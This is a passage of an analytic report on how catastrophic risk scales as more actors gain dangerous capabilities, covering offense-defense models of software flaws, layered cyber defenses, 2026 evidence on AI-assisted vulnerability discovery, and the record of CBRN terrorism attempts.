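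A simple queue shows what overload could add. Suppose that health services can contain three outbreaks at a time, that each outbreak keeps them busy for a year, and that outbreaks start independently of each other. The chance that more than three are in progress at a given moment is then:

| Average number in progress | Chance of more than three |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 14% |
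| 4 | 57% |

If the average number of outbreaks is proportional to N, doubling the number of actors from the first row to the second makes overload about eleven times as likely, so risk in this model grows faster than N. At still lower averages the factor approaches sixteen, because four outbreaks have to coincide and each has become twice as likely. The numbers are only illustrative, and real capacity isn't fixed, since governments can train more staff and build more laboratories if they see the outbreaks coming.

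Imitation could have a similar effect. Bostrom expects people to be more likely to consider destroying a city after someone has done it. If each attack inspires r others on average, and r is below 1, imitation multiplies the total number of attacks by 1/(1 − r). A larger N probably raises r, because more of the people inspired are able to act. Suppose r is proportional to N and equals 0.1 when there are 100,000 capable people. Imitation then adds 11% to the number of attacks with 100,000 capable people, doubles it with 500,000, and multiplies it by ten with 900,000. Beyond a million, each attack leads to more than one other on average, and a chain of attacks can continue until defenders stop it or the willing imitators run out.

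Early attacks may also protect against later ones. Turchin and colleagues compare this to the history of computer viruses. About one new virus a year appeared in the mid-1980s. By 1992 there were thousands, and by 2015 people were creating a million new pieces of malicious software a day, but the internet did not collapse. The first epidemics prompted the spread of antivirus programs, and hackers moved from destroying data for fun to stealing information and demanding ransoms, which require the victim's computer to keep working. So N and a rose enormously while H fell. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a computer's owner survives the infection, and a disease outbreak can spread a long way before governments agree on a response.

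### Whether newcomers are more or less dangerous

All these calculations assume that newly capable people are as willing to attack as those who were capable before. If ability and willingness are correlated, the average attempt rate changes as N grows.

Moving from three standard deviations to two in the table raises N from 13,500 to 227,500. The number of attempts rises 17-fold if the newcomers are as willing as the original group, 2.6-fold if they are only a tenth as willing, and 49-fold if they are three times as willing. The same fall in difficulty can therefore produce a saturating curve or one steeper than proportional.

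When a capability takes years of effort to acquire, some of the people who have it will be those who wanted to use it. Bostrom and colleagues mention this effect among agents who could take some contested step, because those who thought the step was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to take it. If acquiring the capability no longer takes that effort, it also reaches people who had no interest in it, and the average attempt rate falls. The average also falls in Righetti's model.

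Most people who could misuse biology learned it for a job. They have careers to lose and colleagues who would notice odd behavior, and in the United States, institutions that handle dangerous pathogens must assess whether employees with access are suitable. A tool that makes the same ability easy to acquire outside those institutions also removes the screening. It would also reach people who were already willing to cause harm and lacked only the skill. On this account, the average attempt rate per capable actor rises as the number of capable actors, N, grows.

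Which effect is larger probably depends on why the original group acquired the ability. If most of them acquired it in order to attack, the share of capable people who are willing to attack should fall as the ability spreads. That share could easily rise if the ability is a by-product of ordinary scientific training. Neither Righetti nor Bostrom and colleagues measured the correlation between ability and willingness, so a forecast that multiplies N by the old attempt rate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

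### Well-meaning actors

People who intend no harm can increase the number of people able to cause it. In the easy-nukes story, Bostrom thinks someone who opposes a ban on nuclear physics might publish the secret of making the bomb because they believe openness does more good than harm. Every reader could then make one. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several well-meaning agents decides for everyone.

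Bostrom and colleagues give the example of 20 technologically advanced nations that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, and the one that expects a benefit goes ahead. Measure the true value of such a step in units of the typical error in each nation's estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that at least one agent takes a harmful step is:

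| True value of the step | 1 agent | 5 agents | 20 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 37% | 90% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 13% |

The worse the step, the more agents it takes before someone makes the mistake. As with attackers, it matters whether the agents' errors are independent. If all 20 nations rely on the same flawed climate model, their errors coincide, and the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake is hardly higher than for one nation alone.

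Bostrom and colleagues propose three remedies. The simplest is for the agents to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not settle the disagreement, and it can be impossible when the agents don't know who the others are or when the information itself is dangerous to share.

If agents can't communicate, each can estimate what the step would be worth assuming that all the others have judged it harmful. Careful bidders at an auction make a similar adjustment, because winning suggests they overestimated the prize. In a version of the model where proposed steps are worth zero on average, an agent should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two agents, or 1 when there are four. With four agents, this rule cuts the chance that a step with a true value of −1 goes ahead from 50% to about 9%. A step with a true value of +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

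The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but leave the decision to a law, a custom or a vote. A majority vote among five agents approves a step with a true value of −1 only about 3% of the time, whereas at least one of them takes the step 58% of the time if each acts alone. Agents who can't hold a vote can try to predict its result and follow that. The paper's historical example of deferring to the group is the 1974 agreement among American microbiologists to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

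Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own proposal, that much historical progress came from people who defied the majority. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. They suspect that science today has much less deference to correct.

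*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, takes the objection further, arguing that fear of punishment, group loyalty and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. This is persuasive for steps that others can reverse, but less so for publishing a weapon design, which nobody can take back. The post allows for caution about weapons technology, but maintains that the harms there are widely understood and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. One counterexample dates from the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works. The staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together the mechanism and published it because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

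## Models of offense and defense as attackers multiply

In the models so far, the number of attackers grows while defense stays fixed. Real defenders search for weaknesses, repair them and learn from attacks, often with the same tools that attackers use. How quickly risk grows with the number of attackers therefore also depends on how fast defenders' effort grows and how much protection it provides.

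### The balance as a function of investment

The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out an attack and of defending against it. Political scientists have often expressed it as a fixed ratio: if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defenses, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that this definition assumes $6 million would just overcome $2 million, and so on at every scale. They use a contest success function instead:

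E[S] = F(A, D)

Here A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and E[S] is the expected value of S, a measure of the attack's success. Investment can be money or a capability, such as the number of software flaws a team can find in a year. The balance "scales" if it changes when A and D grow by the same factor.

An attacker can walk around half a wall, so a wall along an entire border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

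### Two sides searching for the same flaws

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. N is the number of flaws in the defender's software, not the number of capable actors. The model assumes that the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, that no new flaws appear, and that each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left.

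The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, meaning A flaws or all N, whichever is smaller. The defender finds min(N, D) and misses the rest. Because the two searches are unrelated, each flaw the attacker finds has a chance of (N − min(N, D))/N of being one the defender missed. Multiplying gives the expected number of zero-days:

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides:

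| Effort by each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero-days | Effort an attacker would need to expect one zero-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | no effort is enough |

Extra effort on both sides helps the attacker until each side finds half of the flaws, and helps the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, short for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

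The result depends on how many flaws there are. A defender who finds 1% of them removes only 1% of the attacker's zero-days, so a small defensive search can look almost pointless. Defenders may also never reach saturation if programmers introduce flaws faster than defenders find them. But if both sides use similar automated tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better than the formula predicts.

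### When to expect OD-scaling

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Local defense superiority: an attack on a fully defended point fails.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker can expect to get through somewhere.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, and something substantial if it succeeds at one.

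Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose a ship fires the same number of interceptors at each incoming missile. If each interceptor hits with probability P, and each missile that gets past them hits the ship with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With P at 80%, Q at 100% and two interceptors per missile, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, 10 missiles produce 0.4 hits and 1,000 missiles produce 40, even though the ratio of interceptors to missiles is the same. The ship could prevent this increase only by filling the air around it with interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Defense against drone swarms might reach saturation, because drones can hover and coordinate, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

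### Many attackers and a limited number of flaws

Adding attackers has a different effect from increasing investment. Ten attackers who each find one flaw will sometimes find the same one, so on average they know fewer flaws between them than a single attacker who finds ten. OD-scaling also requires both sides to invest more, and a growing number of attackers does not make defenders do so.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has one attacker, but it extends easily to k attackers who search independently with effort A each. A given attacker misses a given flaw with probability 1 − A/N, and all k miss it with probability (1 − A/N)^k. If the defender has found and patched D flaws, the expected number of unpatched flaws known to at least one attacker is

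(N − D) × (1 − (1 − A/N)^k)

With 10 flaws and an effort of 2 per attacker:

| Attackers (k) | Defender finds 2 | Defender finds 5 | Defender finds 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

The number of known flaws levels off as attackers multiply, and defensive effort lowers the maximum. But harm may keep growing, because a hundred attackers who know the same flaw can use it against a hundred different victims.

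Adding attackers also changes when better tools start to favor defense. Suppose a new tool raises everyone's effort equally. With one attacker, the expected number of zero-days peaks at 2.5, when each side finds five of the ten flaws. With 20 attackers, it peaks at 8.2, when the defender and each attacker find only about 1.4 flaws apiece. Beyond that point, the attackers collectively know nearly all the flaws, so a better tool mostly helps the defender. A world with many attackers starts out much worse off but has more to gain from tools that improve both sides.

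If a single flaw is enough to cause a catastrophe, the defender has to find almost all of the flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws and the defender has patched nine. If each attacker independently has a 20% chance of knowing the last one, the chance that at least one of 20 attackers knows it is about 99%.

### Layers of defense

Most organizations use passwords, firewalls, restricted permissions and monitoring, rather than relying on flawless software, so that an intruder has to get past several obstacles. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) models what happens to these layered defenses if AI lets attackers launch huge numbers of varied attacks at low cost. A revised version for WEIS, a workshop on the economics of information security, uses the same models (Lohn, 2026).

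In the simplest model, N is the number of attack attempts, n is the number of layers, and p is the chance that any one layer fails. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails, which has probability p^n. The chance of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

When L is small, this gives N ≈ L/p^n, which is the at-least-one formula with p^n as the success probability of each attempt. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time hold the chance of a breach to 0.1% over five attempts, and 25 such layers are enough to do the same over a million attempts.

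If N attempts each face n layers of defense, and each layer fails with probability p, the average number of breaches is Np^n. Breaches still grow in proportion to attempts, but the average number per attempt falls exponentially as layers are added. To offset a tenfold increase in attempts, a defender needs about one more layer if each fails 10% of the time, three if each fails 43% of the time, and 22 if each fails 90% of the time.

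Lohn also models defenders who use each layer to gain time to detect an intruder. If they detect intruders at rate λ and each layer takes time τ to overcome, the chance of passing n layers undetected is e^(−λτn). Doubling the speed of both sides leaves λτ unchanged, though faster attackers can make more attempts. If only the attackers double their speed, λτ halves. With 20 layers, a drop in λτ from 1 to 0.5 makes each attempt about 22,000 times as likely to succeed.

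### Attackers who learn

An attacker who learns keeps whatever progress it has made. In Lohn's third model, a layer stays broken once the attacker has broken it, and the attacker keeps trying until it has broken them all or the defender catches it. With p now the chance of breaking a layer on one try, n layers cost n(1 − p)/p failed tries on average. If each try escapes detection with probability u, Lohn gives the chance that at least one of N_A attackers succeeds as

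L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^N_A

His example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 tries to break on average, and the defender detects 5% of failed tries. Breaking all 15 layers therefore involves an average of 285 failed tries, and the chance of escaping detection on all of them is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is 4.4%.

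This figure is far too low if luck varies between attackers, because the formula assigns each of them exactly the average number of failures. An attacker's chance of getting past each layer is p/(1 − (1 − p)u), or 51%, because on any given try it is about as likely to break the layer as to be detected. The chance of passing all 15 layers is therefore about one in 22,000. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

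Getting the risk back below 5% takes 22 layers instead of 15. Lohn's general conclusion still holds, since each further tenfold increase in attackers requires only three or four more layers. But a defender who relied on the example and stopped at 15 would almost certainly suffer a breach.

### When failures are not independent

All of these calculations multiply the layers' chances of failure, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. They may not, because two security products can share a component, and one stolen administrator's password may get an attacker past every layer. Suppose one attempt in a million gets around all the layers at once. The chance of at least one breach in a million attempts is then at least 63%, whether there are 25 layers or 250.

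Dependence between attackers has the opposite effect, as with the known virus designs in Righetti's model. Lohn notes that today's worms and botnets repeat the same technique, so their attempts against a given target usually all fail or all succeed. AI could therefore raise the risk by making attacks more varied, even without adding attackers, though agents built on the same few models may produce many of the same attacks.

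The learning model leaves out two other ways attackers can affect one another. Attackers might tell each other which defenses they have broken, though Lohn expects them to be reluctant because defenders could be listening. When a defender discovers one attack and repairs the damage, the repair also shuts out any other attackers using the same opening.

Within one organization, layers of uneven quality protect better than equally good ones with the same average failure rate, because an attacker has to pass them all and may get stuck at the best. But an attacker who can choose between organizations can pick the weakest, so doubling the defenses of an already strong company does not protect a small hospital. If each layer fails 43% of the time, a million attempts against an organization with 20 layers have about a 5% chance of at least one success, while ten attempts against one with three layers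 have a 56% chance.

### Patches that nobody has installed

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is closed once the defender finds it. In practice, somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it. Attackers can also learn from the published patch where the flaw was.

Suppose that 30% of systems haven't yet installed the patches, and that attackers can exploit every patched flaw on those systems. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the average number of usable flaws per system becomes:

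| Effort by each side | Everyone patches at once | 30% of systems are late |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.0 |

The defensive half of OD-scaling mostly disappears. Even when defenders find every flaw, the late systems still have all ten.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models discovery, patching and the growth of attacker activity together. Its main result is that the slower of the two defensive steps, discovery or patching, limits security, so speeding up the other may achieve little. In its numerical example, AI accelerates attackers and patching, but discovery can't keep up and the number of exploits grows without bound. At present, patching looks more likely to be the slower one.

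### What AI-found flaws did in 2026

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws much better than any public model. The program, Project Glasswing, was for defensive work only. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

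The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were disclosing many flaws that attackers weren't using. Attackers exploited about 6.5 of each month's disclosures within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk's data can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws, but not a moderate rise or fall.

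The number of zero-day attacks did not fall, as it should have if defenders were removing the attackers' zero-days. Mosk suggests that any fall would come with a delay, because most of the zero-days attackers used in those months predated the launch. Another possible explanation, based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, is that the firms' products contain a very large number of flaws. If better tools raised the share of flaws that defenders found from only 1% to 2.5%, the attackers' stock of zero-days would shrink by only about 1.5%.

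The benefit spread beyond the firms with access. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws, found fewer in these firms' software if they had specialized in it, and moved to other companies' products. The study can't show what happens when both sides have such a model, since attackers had no access to Mythos Preview.

Attackers have been exploiting more flaws across all software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that the group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August. The group also counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.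 It attributed the rise to attackers quickly weaponizing high-risk flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days.

AI appears to be speeding up this step. In November, Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had discovered an AI framework designed to analyze patches and generate working attacks from them. Attackers have also started using AI to find new flaws. In May, Google announced that, for the first time, it had found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit.

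Defenders, meanwhile, have far more patches to install. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos found.

Patches can also fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set attacking and defending agents against each other over many rounds. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the source code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. The rounds weren't independent trials, because the agents carried on from one to the next, and few real attackers get to study every repair immediately. Still, finding a flaw clearly doesn't guarantee closing it, so local defense superiority can fail even for a flaw the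 defender knows about.

Zero-days are also only a small part of the problem. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that 20% of breaches involve an exploited flaw and 22% involve abused passwords or other credentials. It argues that known flaws and slow patching remain central to most exploitation.

The 2026 evidence suggests that defenders probably have the advantage at firms that had the best model and could patch quickly, and that attackers probably have it where patching is slow. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) predicted in April that code would eventually be harder to exploit than ever, but only after a "critical window of risk". This is OD-scaling, with an unknown date for the shift from offense to defense. Public models trail restricted ones by months, so early access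 helps defenders get ahead only if they can install their patches in that time.

### Whether the logic carries over to pathogens

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. These attacks differ from software attacks most in how defenses are deployed. A software company can copy a patch to a billion machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured, transported and given to one person at a time. Nearly everyone is therefore unvaccinated for the first months of an outbreak, which makes the late-patching table a better guide than the original model.

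Defenders also can't rewrite the human body to remove its weaknesses, as programmers can with code. And if there are as many possible attacks as Sotos fears, developing a countermeasure for each would be more like missile defense than a search for ten flaws.

But some defenses work against many diseases at once. Clean indoor air and good masks reduce the spread of most airborne infections, known or not. They also don't have to stop every infection. If each case would otherwise infect three others on average, an outbreak dies out once precautions stop more than two-thirds of those infections. Saturation could therefore be easier to reach here than in software, where one remaining flaw may be enough for an attack to succeed.

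Lohn's layers partly apply to biological attacks. Early detection, protective equipment, isolation and vaccines each reduce the harm from an outbreak, and their effects multiply if they fail independently, but a slow government could delay all of them. In Lohn's learning model, defenders who detect an intruder remove it and repair everything, with no loss, whereas by the time doctors notice an unusual disease, the attack has already infected people. The equivalent of catching an intruder early is stopping the plot before any release, which is mainly the job of police, laboratories and suppliers.

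### Whether the balance ever changes much

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technology shifts the balance far in either direction. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, which gave criminals and terrorists enormous computing power, but cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude with no noticeable effect on biological attacks. War deaths per capita show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. He concludes that anyone who predicts a radical shift has the burden of proof. He tentatively attributes the stability to attackers also being defenders. Invaders must hold what they conquer, and hackers need good security themselves.

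Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*. He was mainly concerned with whether humanity could defend itself against a hostile AI, but most of his objections apply to human attackers too. He argued that war deaths don't measure the balance, because strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He also argued that a temporary advantage can be enough for an invader, because a society that has been wiped out gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. And some attackers, he noted, may not need to defend themselves against their own weapon.

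That last objection seems especially strong for lone attackers. A state that develops a new weapon expects its rivals to copy it, so it has a reason to work on defenses, but a member of the apocalyptic residual has little to protect. Tabarrok's explanation therefore applies much better to states and professional criminals than to the people who matter most when a catastrophic capability spreads.

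O'Keefe also observed that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict before 1600 killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several have in each century since. A reader of his post suggested that wars now involve more of the planet at once but are no more destructive for the countries that fight them. By the reader's figure, the English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population, but it barely raised the worldwide death rate.

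*A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, a follow-up to Tabarrok's post, adds that defenders adapt in proportion to what they could lose. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any countermeasure that costs less than the carrier. Accurate rifles made it much easier to kill a president from a distance, and the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass.

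This is a good reason not to extrapolate from the attackers' capabilities alone, but it assumes that an affordable countermeasure exists and that defenders adopt it in time. A rifleman killed John F. Kennedy in an open car in 1963, and presidents have mostly ridden in armored cars since. A country can adapt like this after losing a president, but it can't count on adapting after an attack that kills most of its people.

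## The record of terrorist and lone-actor attempts

Every model above depends on the attempt rate and the success probability, and past attacks are the main evidence for both. The relevant attacks involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most recorded cases are threats, abandoned plots or failed attempts.

### From interest to harm

Binder and Ackerman (2019), in *Pick Your POICN*, introduced a database of 517 CBRN events from 1990 to 2017. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, the project page of the research consortium that maintains it, the database covers ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, extended the count to 2024:

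| Stage reached | Events, 1990–2024 |
|---|---|
| Any plot, attempt or attack | 593 |
| Attack or attempted attack | 284 |
| Attack that apparently injured someone with a CBRN agent | 159 |
| Attack known to have killed someone with a CBRN agent | 65 |

The known deaths total 546, or about 16 a year. The true number is probably higher, because the death toll for 28 of the attacks is unclear from public reports.

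Chemical weapons are by far the most common in the record. By Binder's percentages, about 456 events involved a chemical agent, and 237 of these, roughly half, became attacks. About 132 involved a biological agent, and only 28 of these became attacks. Half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from person to person. Since 2011, every recorded biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, so the record contains very few attempts with agents that could start an epidemic.

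*Terrorism-Related Chemical, Biological, Radiation, and Nuclear Attacks*, which used the Global Terrorism Database, found a similar pattern of deaths. The 390 CBRN attacks it identified from 1970 to 2018 killed 930 people, 921 of them in chemical attacks.

For biological weapons alone, the most careful historical count is by Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*. His 2001 revision examined 269 alleged cases from the twentieth century and confirmed 180. In 97 of these, nearly all of them hoaxes or threats, he could not tell whether the perpetrator was a terrorist or an ordinary criminal. The others divide as follows:

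| Furthest stage confirmed | Terrorist cases | Criminal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Threat or hoax | 13 | 29 |
| Interest in an agent | 6 | 4 |
| Acquired an agent | 3 | 7 |
| Used an agent or tried to | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 27 | 56 |

Only one of the five terrorist groups that used or tried to use a biological agent is known to have harmed anyone. In 1984, the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant food to keep townspeople from voting in an election. About 751 people fell ill and nobody died.

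The share of interested people who go on to acquire or use an agent is lower than the counts in either table suggest. A plot enters the record only if somebody notices it, and a person who thinks about a weapon for a week and gives up usually leaves no trace.

POICN also provides a rough test of the proportional model. The number of people with the knowledge to attempt a simple chemical or biological attack has almost certainly grown since 1990, yet events have generally declined since about 2000, and no year after 2017 had more than ten. The peaks in attacks came mostly from a few organizations: Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and Islamic State from 2014 to 2017. At least 43% of all attacks took place during an active insurgency. For attacks of this kind, the number of attempts seems to depend much more on which organizations exist than on how many people have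 the skills.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that his followers should hasten the apocalypse. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, uses interviews with former leaders of the cult about its weapons programs. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

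By 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties there, and millions of dollars it was willing to spend on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological program had trained in veterinary medicine and then done doctoral studies in virology. Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released material it intended as a biological weapon, including near the Japanese parliament and two US naval bases, but as far as anyone knows, this harmed no one. Its chemical program worked, and in 1995 its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured thousands.

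Bleek thinks the cult most likely never obtained a harmful form of either biological agent it tried to use, and that several later obstacles would probably have stopped it even if it had. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports Danzig's view that growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

*New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's summary, which describes a trade-off between secrecy and skill. Aum's leaders did the key work themselves, which helped keep it secret but shut out people whose skills they needed. Its 10,000 members therefore helped the group much less than one might expect. The hierarchy also gave control to people with poor judgment.

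This case is good evidence that money and intent aren't enough, but weak evidence about how often a biological attack would fail. Suppose a group makes ten releases and all fail. If the releases are independent trials, a success probability above about 26% is unlikely, because it would produce ten failures less than 5% of the time. But if all ten fail because the group never had a harmful agent, they amount to one failed trial, which rules out very little. Bleek also attributes much of the failure to bungling that another group might avoid.

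Less reassuringly, Aum's leaders kept going after accidents and repeated failures, and they moved from killing individual opponents to attempting mass murder with little sign of hesitation. CNAS (2011) quotes a comparison of extremist groups to Russian roulette, in which most groups turn out to be harmless and a few do not. If that is right, the chance that one of them is both determined and competent would rise in proportion to the number of groups.

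### The 2001 anthrax letters

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The FBI and the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, had carried out the attacks alone. He had died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were drafting charges, so the case never went to trial.

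The dispute is mainly about the genetic evidence. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the Justice Department's statement that investigators had "conclusively determined" that the spores came from a batch that Ivins created and maintained. A National Research Council committee disagreed that the evidence was conclusive. According to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the genetic similarities were consistent with the FBI's account, but investigators had not fully explored other explanations. The committee made no finding on Ivins's guilt.

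GAO's *Anthrax* (2014), an audit for Congress, found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic results. The audit took no position on who was responsible. Frontline's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation* (2014) reports the FBI's reply that the science was never the sole basis for its conclusion. It also quotes Ivins's lawyer, who said investigators had evidence that his client worked some unexplained overtime, but none that he prepared the anthrax.

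If the FBI is right, the attacker already had the training, equipment and material through a trusted position at work, so he faced none of Aum's difficulties. This fits Binder's wider finding that sophisticated work with biological agents is extremely rare among non-state attackers and confined to criminal cases involving insiders. If the FBI is wrong, the real attacker escaped the largest investigation of a biological attack in US history, and such investigations deter attackers less than they appear to.

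Five deaths is a poor measure of what a skilled insider could do, because nobody has established how many people the sender wanted to kill.

### What few or no attempts can establish

Suppose that nobody in some capable population has ever tried a particular attack. The attempt rate may still be above zero, since a low rate would usually produce no attempts either. If attempts are independent and each actor makes them at an average rate a, the chance of seeing none in T actor-years is e^(−aT). This falls to 5% when aT is about 3, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The 95% upper bound on the attempt rate is therefore

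a ≈ 3/T

With 10,000 capable people and 30 years without an attempt, T is 300,000 and the bound is one attempt per 100,000 person-years. The same method gives bounds when a few attempts have occurred:

| Attempts in 300,000 actor-years | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 63,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 150,000 | 1 in 48,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 29,000 |

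A bound of one in 100,000 a year still allows one attempt every ten years among 10,000 people, or ten attempts a year among a million. Righetti's guess for biology PhDs, 0.3 per million a year, is about 33 times lower than that bound. Ruling out any rate above his guess would require observing 10,000 people for a thousand years without an attempt.

The bound is still more useful than projecting the past forward. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that a forecaster in 1864 who relied only on history would have expected no US president to be killed in office during the next 40 years, but three were. Seventy-five years without an assassination gives an upper bound of 4% a year, or an average of 1.6 killings over 40 years. At that rate, three or more would happen in about one 40-year period in five.

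The same discussion notes that terrorist attacks tend to come in clusters, which weakens the bound. If each cluster contains five attempts on average, 300,000 quiet actor-years limit the rate of clusters to one in 100,000, but the rate of attempts could be five times as high. Even without clustering, the bound doubles to one in 50,000 if the authorities notice only half of all attempts. And if the record reliably shows only catastrophes, their absence limits a × s but not a alone.

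The estimated rate of attacks also depends on which population is counted. One attack among 1,000 military anthrax researchers over 30 years would be a rate of one in 30,000 per person per year. Among 100,000 biologists, it would be one in 3 million. Choosing the narrow group because the attacker belonged to it will overestimate how dangerous its members are, while the wide group includes many people who could never have carried out the attack.

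A bound that holds for today's capable people may not hold for people who become capable later, because they may lack the careers and colleagues that restrain trained biologists. Binder finds that people who have pursued CBRN weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. A tool that supplied those skills would expand the capable group to include people who have already shown they are willing to pursue such weapons.

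Suppose 10,000 trained people together make one attack attempt every ten years, the highest rate the bound allows. Adding 50 people who have previously sought such weapons, each with a 2% chance of making an attempt in a given year, would add an average of one attempt a year. The number of capable people would rise by half a percent, while the average number of attempts per year would be eleven times as high.

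### Many small attacks and a few enormous ones

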